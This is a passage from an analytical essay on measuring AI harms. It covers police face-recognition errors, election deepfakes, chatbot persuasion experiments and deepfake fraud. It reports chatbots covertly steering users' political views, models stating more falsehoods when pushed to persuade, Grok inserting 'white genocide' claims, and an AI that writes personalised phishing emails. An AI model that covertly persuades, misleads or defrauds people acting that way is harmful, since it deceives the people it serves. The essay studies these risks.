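The laboratory also calculated who would be wrongly matched if the probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, though they make up 1% of arrests. For Asian men the figures are 27% and 7%, and for white men 29% and 69%. The real database does not hold equal numbers of each group, so the actual shares will differ.

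Other differences between the test and police work could matter more. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the photographers retook any that were blurred. The photographs police use are often much worse. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a Scottish review that found a sizeable portion of recent custody images unusable for face searches.

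The real database also holds 19 million images, about a hundred times as many as the one in the test, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike. If each image had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.04% would grow to about 4%, and a rate of 2.7% to about 94%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to involve the same few faces, but the laboratory's percentages may still not hold for a database this large.

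### Why arrests do not reveal the error rate

For an innocent person to be arrested because of a search, several things must go wrong one after another. Leaving aside searches in which the right person also appears on the list, the chance that a search ends this way is

u × f × c × a

Here u is the share of searches for people who are not in the database, f is the false positive identification rate, c is the chance that an operator accepts the wrong face, and a is the chance that officers then arrest that person. To get the expected number of *reported* wrongful arrests, we multiply by the number of searches and by r, the chance that the force recognises its mistake and reports it as the result of a face search.

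The table follows a year's searches through these steps in two imaginary countries. Its numbers are invented, though 300,000 searches a year is close to the British total. In half of the searches, the person in the picture is not in the database.

| Step | Error-prone software, careful police | Accurate software, careless police |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for people not in the database | 150,000 | 150,000 |
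| Software returns a wrong face | 10%, or 15,000 | 0.1%, or 150 |
| Operator accepts it | 1%, or 150 | 40%, or 60 |
| Officers arrest that person | 2%, or 3 | 33%, or 20 |
| Force reports the mistake | 10%, or 0.3 | 50%, or 10 |

The software in the right-hand column makes a hundred times fewer errors, yet it leads to almost seven times as many wrongful arrests and more than thirty times as many reports of them. In the country with the worse software, the chance of a year without any reports is about 74%. Someone who judged the two programs by reported wrongful arrests would choose the less accurate one.

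Even a perfect count of wrongful arrests would give only the product of f, u, c and a, so one would need to know u, c and a to work back to f. The laboratory states that its evaluation did not cover the operators' part. A test of the operators would have to use the software's own mistakes. The software returns a wrong face because it closely resembles the face in the probe, so an operator who can easily tell two random strangers apart may do much worse with these pairs. One way to measure c would be to mix known wrong matches into operators' ordinary work and count how many they accept.

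A clean record is still evidence about the system as a whole. By the rule of three described earlier, a year of 300,000 searches with no wrongful arrests would suggest a rate of at most one per 100,000 searches, or three a year. That assumes every wrongful arrest comes to light, and if only one in ten does, the limit is thirty a year.

The record also leaves out everything short of an arrest. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a wrong match. They also report that the Metropolitan Police's live street cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. Thompson says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include him even if it covered live cameras.

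The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, acknowledged in its response to the test that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design". The police could fairly reply that the operator and the officer are part of the design and may be the reason no harm has been found. That reply depends on c and a, however, and the police have published no measurement of either.

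### The threshold that the police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, from an earlier review by the same laboratory. Wilding and Boffey found this in documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

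The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

How strongly the episode suggests that the police cared more about leads than about fairness depends on how useful the lost matches were, which the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure.

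If police photographs were as good as the laboratory's, the software would find between 92% and 97% of the people who are in the database at a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90, and would almost never return anyone else. If 14% of searches produced a match at the higher threshold, the right person must then have been in the database in about 15% of searches. Before the change, 56 of every 100 searches produced a match, but a lower threshold cannot find people who are not in the database, so about 41 of those searches returned only wrong faces. On this assumption, the higher threshold lost the police roughly one good lead in every 100 searches and spared them about 41 false ones.

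Suppose instead that the photographs were so poor that pictures of the right person often scored between the two thresholds. The right person might have been in the database in 50 of every 100 searches. Searches at the higher threshold would have found at most 14 of those people and missed at least 36. In that case, the forces would have been right that the change had ruined a useful tool.

The truth is probably between these extremes. The police could get a more precise answer by checking how many of the extra matches led to a confirmed suspect. The complaints that Wilding and Boffey quote are about the number of leads, and a month was hardly long enough to learn how many were good.

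Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The answer is no if the photographs were good, because the matches that disappeared were mostly worthless, but it may have been yes for this software if the photographs were poor.

Either way, the council knew of the bias, had a remedy in place and withdrew it. This is good evidence that it was willing to accept the bias in exchange for more matches, but much weaker evidence that it was indifferent to the bias, since a chief who disliked the bias but believed the complaints might have made the same choice. A better test is what the authorities do when they can remove the bias without losing leads. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias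 reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, on the laboratory's images, the replacement found every person in the database and returned no wrong faces for any group across a range of thresholds.

The speed of the change counts for less in the authorities' favour. In late 2025 the database was still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades significantly reduced bias. If that is right, the police could have got at least some of that reduction without losing any matches.

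The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the published results narrow it down. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, it reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The police therefore seem to have been using a threshold at which the differences between groups are large. The summary says the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances", but for Black women who were not in the database, those circumstances included at least one search in ten.

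### After the first reported wrongful arrest

A wrongful arrest in January 2026 ended the clean record. It proved that a wrong match could pass every check, which earlier evidence had left open. It did not show that the software had become worse, and it changed the statistics only a little. If every case comes to light, one arrest raises the upper limit on the expected number of wrongful arrests from three to just under five.

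His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, learned much more by examining how forces work, and published its findings in November 2026. The official name for these searches is retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

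These findings bear directly on the chance that officers arrest the person the operator has accepted (a). The Home Office had said that investigators always make further enquiries. The inspectors' evidence shows that some officers break this rule or have never learned it, so the rule alone cannot explain why so few arrests were reported.

Inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which supports the view that police photographs are worse than those used in the laboratory. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted. Each of these images creates another chance of a false match with someone who should no longer be in the database.

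Poor records make the count of arrests even less reliable. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors found that police did not always log their searches. If an officer does not record that a suspect's name came from a face search, nobody may connect a later mistake with the software. This lowers r, so careless forces may report fewer mistakes than careful ones.

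CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026, when police made 291,341 searches and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The police may have lowered the threshold again or begun to use better photographs, or the two figures may count different things. Neither a rise in matches nor the earlier fall measures how well the searches worked, because a match can be of the wrong person.

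Regulators can ask for the records that would fill some of these gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office told Computer Weekly that audits are a core part of its work on police face recognition, and it audited the Metropolitan Police in November 2026. The same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a law on the technology and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance. If that body required forces to record every search and its outcome, it could estimate c and a for the first time.

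The new software will make such records more necessary, because operators who see far fewer wrong faces on their lists may come to trust the ones that still appear. If f fell a hundredfold while c rose tenfold, wrongful arrests would fall only tenfold, and each would be harder for the suspect to dispute.

### When officials call a match definitive

US immigration officers identify people by photographing their faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. British policy treats a match as a lead to check, but American officials called a match from this app "definitive". The app gave one woman two different names, both wrong.

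Two different names cannot both be right, so it was clear that something had failed even without knowing who the woman was. The case disproves the claim that a match is definitive, but we cannot calculate an error rate from it without knowing the number of scans.

It also does not show why the app failed. If the app always names the closest face in its database, it will give a stranger's name to a woman who is not in the database, and a second photograph from a slightly different angle could easily produce another stranger's name. But a poor photograph or a mislabelled record could also produce a wrong name. An investigator would need the app's scores, its threshold and the records it searched to distinguish between these explanations.

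Calling a match definitive also changes what a count of mistakes can measure. If officers really detained everyone whom the app linked to a person they could lawfully detain, no officer would catch its errors before they led to wrongful detentions. The number of wrongful detentions would then reflect the software's mistakes far more closely than the number of wrongful arrests in Britain does.

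## AI and election misinformation: little visible harm, strong results in experiments

The harm from election misinformation is harder to count than wrongful arrests, because a voter persuaded by a fake video may never find out that it was fake. In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. By December most observers had concluded that AI had done little damage. A year later, two large sets of experiments found that chatbots could change political opinions more than campaign advertising usually does.

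These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different things. The observers mostly counted fake images, recordings and videos that became public. The experimenters measured how private conversations affected people who agreed to have them. Such conversations leave nothing public for fact-checkers to find.

### What observers counted in 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A California candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

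The best-known fake was a recorded phone call in which President Biden seemed to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar. A human impersonator would have charged more, but the price of the recording was trivial compared with the $6 million that regulators fined the political consultant behind the call.

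These estimates compare the prices of single fakes, but AI might matter more to someone who wants ten thousand different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that spreading misinformation is harder than making it, and that the people who consume it mostly agree with it already. They may be right, but the database can't confirm it because it doesn't show how many people saw each fake or what they believed afterwards.

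The database also depends on what journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many entries may be missing, and they found one "AI" video that really showed a hired actor. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election. Undercounting would distort this ratio only if checkers missed one kind more often than the other. They may miss a larger share of the AI fakes, since a good deepfake is harder to spot than a clumsy edit.

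The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, searched for cases of AI misinformation that had spread widely. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that it confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European ones. DIGIT reports that the institute again found viral examples in the American election, but no measurable effect on the result. In written evidence to Parliament, the institute explained that there was far less misleading AI content than other misleading content, and that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their politics.

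The count of 16 viral AI fakes is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If fakes had moved the British vote by ten points, researchers would almost certainly have found more of them, or found that those 16 had enormous audiences. But if fakes had moved the vote by half a point, the number of viral cases could have been the same. Nobody could have detected the shift in the result, because opinion polls often miss by more than that and there was no equivalent election without deepfakes to compare. A finding of "no measurable effect" is about as probable with a half-point shift as with none, so it barely helps us choose between them. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* says that researchers have no agreed framework for measuring the impact of foreign influence campaigns.

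Counting changed votes leaves out other harms. A researcher PolitiFact interviewed thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Politicians can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and a list of fakes would not include such cases.

### What Meta could see

Platforms have better data than outside researchers, so the Turing Institute's *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) recommends a law to give researchers access to some of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published a few figures in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024). Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major elections.

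The figure is a share of the ratings made by Meta's fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), not of all content on Facebook or even all false content. It therefore depends on what the partners chose to check and whether they could tell that AI had made it. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had admitted that the company's detection of AI content was imperfect and that people could tamper with the watermarks it relies on, according to Rappler's *AI-generated election content not happening at systematic level*. The figure also gives a fake that ten people saw the same weight as one that ten million saw.

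Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the election. That is strong evidence of demand for such pictures but weak evidence of attempts to deceive, since many people who ask for a picture of a politician want it as a joke. The figure also doesn't show how many people then used another company's generator.

Meta used a different standard for covert influence operations, in which a government or another group runs fake accounts. It judged them mainly by whether they had built real audiences. Of the roughly 20 new operations it removed in 2024, most had struggled to do so, and some had bought fake followers to look more popular. Meta said AI had given these operations only "incremental" gains in productivity and content.

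Audience size is a sensible measure, because an operation that nobody follows can't persuade anyone, and audiences are easier to observe than changes of mind. But Meta could assess only the operations it caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice and found a larger audience. Clegg also says that many operations moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that fake videos linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. The count on one platform can therefore be low because its defences worked, even if the total across platforms hardly changed.

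### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. Those a model had tried to persuade agreed 9.4 points more, on average, than a control group. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

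Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Instructing them to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing them only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

The information was often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. This could mean that falsehoods persuade people, or that a model pushed to produce more claims gets more of them wrong. To test this, the researchers told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of producing more claims.

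The same month, Lin and colleagues reported in Nature on conversations about real candidates. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the conversations were about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. It was probably smaller for the presidential candidates because most people had already heard a lot about them.

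In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones.

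The researchers changed one feature of the model's behaviour and held the rest nearly constant, so we can learn something about how the persuasion works without examining the model's internals. They also contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the effect fades this fast, a conversation just before an election matters much more than one several months earlier.

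All these figures come from study participants. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the Nature experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. The experiments set a lower bound on what chatbots can do when people listen to them, but they do not show how many people would listen outside a study.

### Reach and persuasion

The effect of a persuasive technology on an election depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. Its marginal effect is then:

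added votes = (R × p) − (R′ × p′)

R is the number of people the AI reaches, and p is the average change in each person's chance of supporting the cause. R′ and p′ are the same quantities for whatever the campaign would have used instead.

In a survey experiment reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, of which about five remained several weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

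People pay less attention to a video ad at home than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain in ordinary viewing. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The table applies these figures to a million people who each see one ad.

| Advertisement | People who get the message | Lasting effect on each | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
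| Invitation to talk to a chatbot | about 8,800 | 5 points | about 440 |
| Video, lowest expert estimate | 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 500 |
| Video, median expert estimate | 1,000,000 | 0.7 points | 7,000 |

A chatbot conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as the video in the second row, but a campaign that switched from the video to the chatbot would lose about 60 votes, or more than 6,500 on the median estimate.

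Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots might be cheaper than video ads, at $48 to $74 per vote gained compared with $100. That comparison uses the lowest expert estimate of the video's effect and assumes that the chatbot is just as persuasive outside the experiment. With the median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per vote. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the effect is lost outside the experiment, which nobody has measured.

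In the same example, the chatbot would gain about 880 votes if it were twice as persuasive, but 5,000 if one person in ten accepted the invitation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general point that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

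However, people already talk to chatbots about other things, so a company that controls one would not need to invite them to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for about three months. For the last eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

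The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion shifted answers by one percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

Low reach explains only part of the gap. Four in ten participants in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 on those who got the intended argument. So low reach cut the effect roughly in half, and the remaining factor of five came from weaker persuasion. The weaker persuasion isn't surprising, since the stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared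 with 212 in the open ones.

A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which reports another 2026 experiment, suggests that users who notice the bias may also be less persuaded.

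The study doesn't show that stealth persuasion is harmless. The uncertainty around the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a 3.7-point shift would decide many elections. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more familiar issues.

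### Spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. According to one count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), they spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting these ads as in the 2024 elections. That implies they spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because the earlier spending was so small. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party made 90% of the ads.

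Most of the $187 million went toward showing the ads, and a television slot costs the same whether AI or a film crew made the ad. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $100 a vote, that much advertising, AI-made or not, might win almost 1.9 million votes if the last showing worked as well as the first and nobody advertised on the other side. But if the campaigns would have bought the same slots anyway, AI contributed only the difference in effect between the AI-made ads and the ones they replaced, plus the effect of whatever the campaigns did with the money they saved on production. That contribution could be close to zero, or negative if viewers disliked the AI-made ads.

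Election results can't reveal the effect of AI ads either. Campaigns spend most where a race is close, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would also compare close races with safe ones. Because nearly all the ads came from one side, their effect is also mixed up with everything else that helped or hurt Republicans that year. A campaign could measure the effect by making an ad with AI and another version without it, then choosing at random which towns see each. In late October, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote that the electoral and social impact was yet to be seen, and spending figures don't measure it. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising in general changes the vote by less than one percentage point.

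*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share is probably higher, because labeled ads are easy to count and the ones researchers missed are mostly unlabeled.

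A missing label is poor evidence of an intention to deceive. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute missing labels to differing state laws, which leave many campaigns with no duty to disclose. Some of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of people who make political content, found that they often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risk. Viewers don't need a label to recognize an absurd cartoon of an opponent as fake, but they do need one for an invented speech by a Texas Senate candidate. An ad's content is therefore better evidence of its maker's purpose than a missing label.

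### Chatbots that give voters wrong answers

Voters can also get false information from a tool that nobody set up to mislead them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer questions about elections incorrectly. They attribute the errors to the limits of the models, which sometimes make things up. They add that users rely on the answers too much because they don't get a clear warning about these limits.

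Late in the 2024 American campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Perplexity, a competitor, kept answering and said its product was highly accurate. Restricting a chatbot prevents wrong answers, but it also keeps voters from getting correct ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan give no error rate, and a rate from a test might not hold for real voters, who may ask easier questions than the testers or check the answers. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. To estimate how many people missed a vote because of a wrong answer, researchers would need to know how many of these conversations were about deadlines and polling places, the error rate on those questions, and the share of people who relied on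 the answer. Such an error could keep someone from voting without changing anyone's opinion, so none of the persuasion experiments would detect it.

The fake Biden call and a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline can both keep someone at home on election day, but they support very different conclusions about the purpose behind them. The consultant paid for a recording that told people not to vote, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to do that. One would expect outdated answers from any model trained on old web pages, whether or not its maker cared about elections. Kapoor and Narayanan accordingly counted chatbot errors as non-deceptive.

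Companies can still be responsible for errors they didn't intend. In 2024, Meta made its chatbot respond to questions about when and how to vote by linking to official sources, so a fairly easy remedy exists. If a company knew its chatbot was giving wrong dates and did nothing, that would be evidence that it accepted the errors.

Errors that favour one side can also arise by accident, though they look more suspicious. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models made more inaccurate claims in all three countries when they argued for right-leaning candidates. The researchers had instructed the models to stick to the facts and had not asked for this imbalance.

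Some behaviour is much harder to explain as an accident. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatment. Bad information about South Africa in the model would not explain why the subject came up in those conversations. The behaviour was strong evidence that somebody had changed Grok's instructions or training, but finding out who did it and why would require the company's records.

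## AI-assisted fraud: counting cases when no one knows the total

Fraud leaves clearer traces than an attempt to change someone's vote, because money goes missing and the victim usually knows how much. Victims are much less able to tell whether AI wrote the email they answered or generated the voice they heard, yet the FBI's figure for AI-related fraud starts from what they wrote in their complaints.

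### The video call at Arup

In late January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The email led to a video conference about confidential transactions. According to police, as reported by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024), everyone else on the call looked and sounded like a colleague but was a deepfake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. According to Fortune (2024), he had put aside his initial suspicions and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

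Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images and had not broken into its systems. A senior police officer told reporters, including Hong Kong Free Press (2024), that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim, so the call was simpler than the phrase "deepfake video conference" suggests. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024, adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. It describes the method as what the police believed, since their investigation was still open.

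The case sets a lower bound on capability, because a recorded fake, with an email before it and text messages after it, was enough to win over an employee who had doubts. The case does not show that anyone could hold a convincing live conversation behind a false face in January 2024. The police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head or answer a question, which a recording can't do on request. That advice may be much less useful against a live fake.

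Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. Besides the deepfake, the fraudsters needed a story that explained the secrecy, an employee who could authorise payments, and accounts ready to receive the money. CSIS recommends that evaluators identify which bottleneck a model removes for a particular criminal. At Arup, that bottleneck was probably the employee's suspicion, since he paid only after the deepfake call.

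Greig also said that attacks on the company were regular and rising sharply, according to Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*. His remark is evidence of many attempts, but neither it nor a single theft shows how often attempts succeed.

### What the Hong Kong police counted

The Hong Kong police have counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023. They recorded three cases from January to November 2024, according to *LCQ21*, another written answer from the Hong Kong government. Figures in ADCC's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a summary from the force's anti-deception centre, imply a police total for all deception in 2024 of about 44,500 cases and HK$9.2 billion in losses. Known deepfakes therefore made up roughly one case in 15,000, but the Arup theft alone accounted for about 2% of the losses.

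The two written answers describe four cases, two of which the police found through their own intelligence work. In one, a gang had used face-swapping software for about ten months to apply for loans in other people's names. In the other, a syndicate used deepfakes in online romances across Asia and took more than HK$360 million. If police found half the known cases without a victim recognising a fake, there may be many more that nobody has recognised.

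The Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to the government's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). By the rule of three, that count would put the rate below about one in 3,900, but only if the police can recognise every deepfake. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the year before, the largest fraud of the first nine months, worth HK$145 million, involved a deepfake of someone the victim knew.

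Other counts can differ widely. The legislator whose question prompted the June 2024 answer cited a study that found a tenfold rise in Hong Kong's deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year. The police recorded one case in that quarter and none in the same quarter of 2023. Both counts could be right if the study counted attempts, such as fake faces that an identity check rejected, while the police counted reported crimes.

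Hong Kong police received 2,143 reports of blackmail between January 2025 and May 2026, but no one knows how many involved AI. The government's *LCQ11* explains that the police keep no separate figure for AI because it is a tool rather than a category of crime.

### Where the FBI's $893 million comes from

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a far larger number, 22,364 complaints labelled as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in total in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The AI label was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

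An appendix defines a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the definition does not require anyone to establish that the criminals used AI. If the Hong Kong police had found AI in the same share of cases as the FBI, they would have recorded nearly a thousand AI cases in 2024 instead of three. The FBI's wider definition probably explains much of the gap, since it covers chatbots and all other AI as well as deepfakes.

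| Type of complaint (FBI, 2025) | All complaints | Refer to AI | Share of complaints | Losses where AI is mentioned | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |

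(The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that refer to AI.)

The count can include cases that didn't involve AI and miss cases that did. Someone who lost money on a worthless "AI trading" platform may well mention AI even if the criminals used none, while a victim who answered a well-written email has no reason to mention it, even if a chatbot wrote the email. People over 60 referred to AI in 1.6% of their complaints, below the average of 2.2%. Criminals may have used AI on them less often, or older victims may have been less likely to suspect it.

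The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if victims spotted AI every time and most investment fraud didn't use it.

The Arup theft fits the category of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into making a payment. Only 135 complaints in this category mentioned AI, with total losses of about $30 million. One more theft the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that sum, so a single case could cause a large change from one year to the next.

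### The forecast of $40 billion

In a widely repeated forecast, the consultancy Deloitte projected in 2024 that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte gave the growth rate as 32% a year, but at that rate losses would reach about $37 billion in 2027.

The starting figure cannot measure AI fraud, because it is almost as large as the $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime that people reported to the FBI in 2023. Anyone who quotes the $40 billion as the future cost of AI fraud is therefore counting much fraud that involves no AI.

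Even if the forecast came true, that would not confirm AI's part in the rise. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. To reach $40 billion in 2027, they would now have to grow by about 38% a year, which is still slower than they grew before chatbots became popular.

### Experiments on phishing and romance scams

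*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of misuse into three stages: whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way. The Arup case shows that recorded deepfakes can be used for fraud, which is the first stage. The second stage requires experiments, because complaints come mostly from people the fraud worked on.

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues published such an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain clicks, passwords or money. They sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and recorded who clicked the link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click. Emails that human experts had written for each recipient got 54%, as did emails from an AI system that researched the recipients and wrote to them without human help. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56%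 clicked.

Human experts also achieved the difference between 12% and 54%, so it is not the effect of AI. It mostly reflects the advantage of a personal email over a generic one. The useful comparison is between the AI and the experts, but it is imprecise. If each group had about 25 people, the true difference could be almost 28 points in either direction. The study shows that AI can very likely write effective personal phishing emails, but not whether it is somewhat better or worse at this than an expert.

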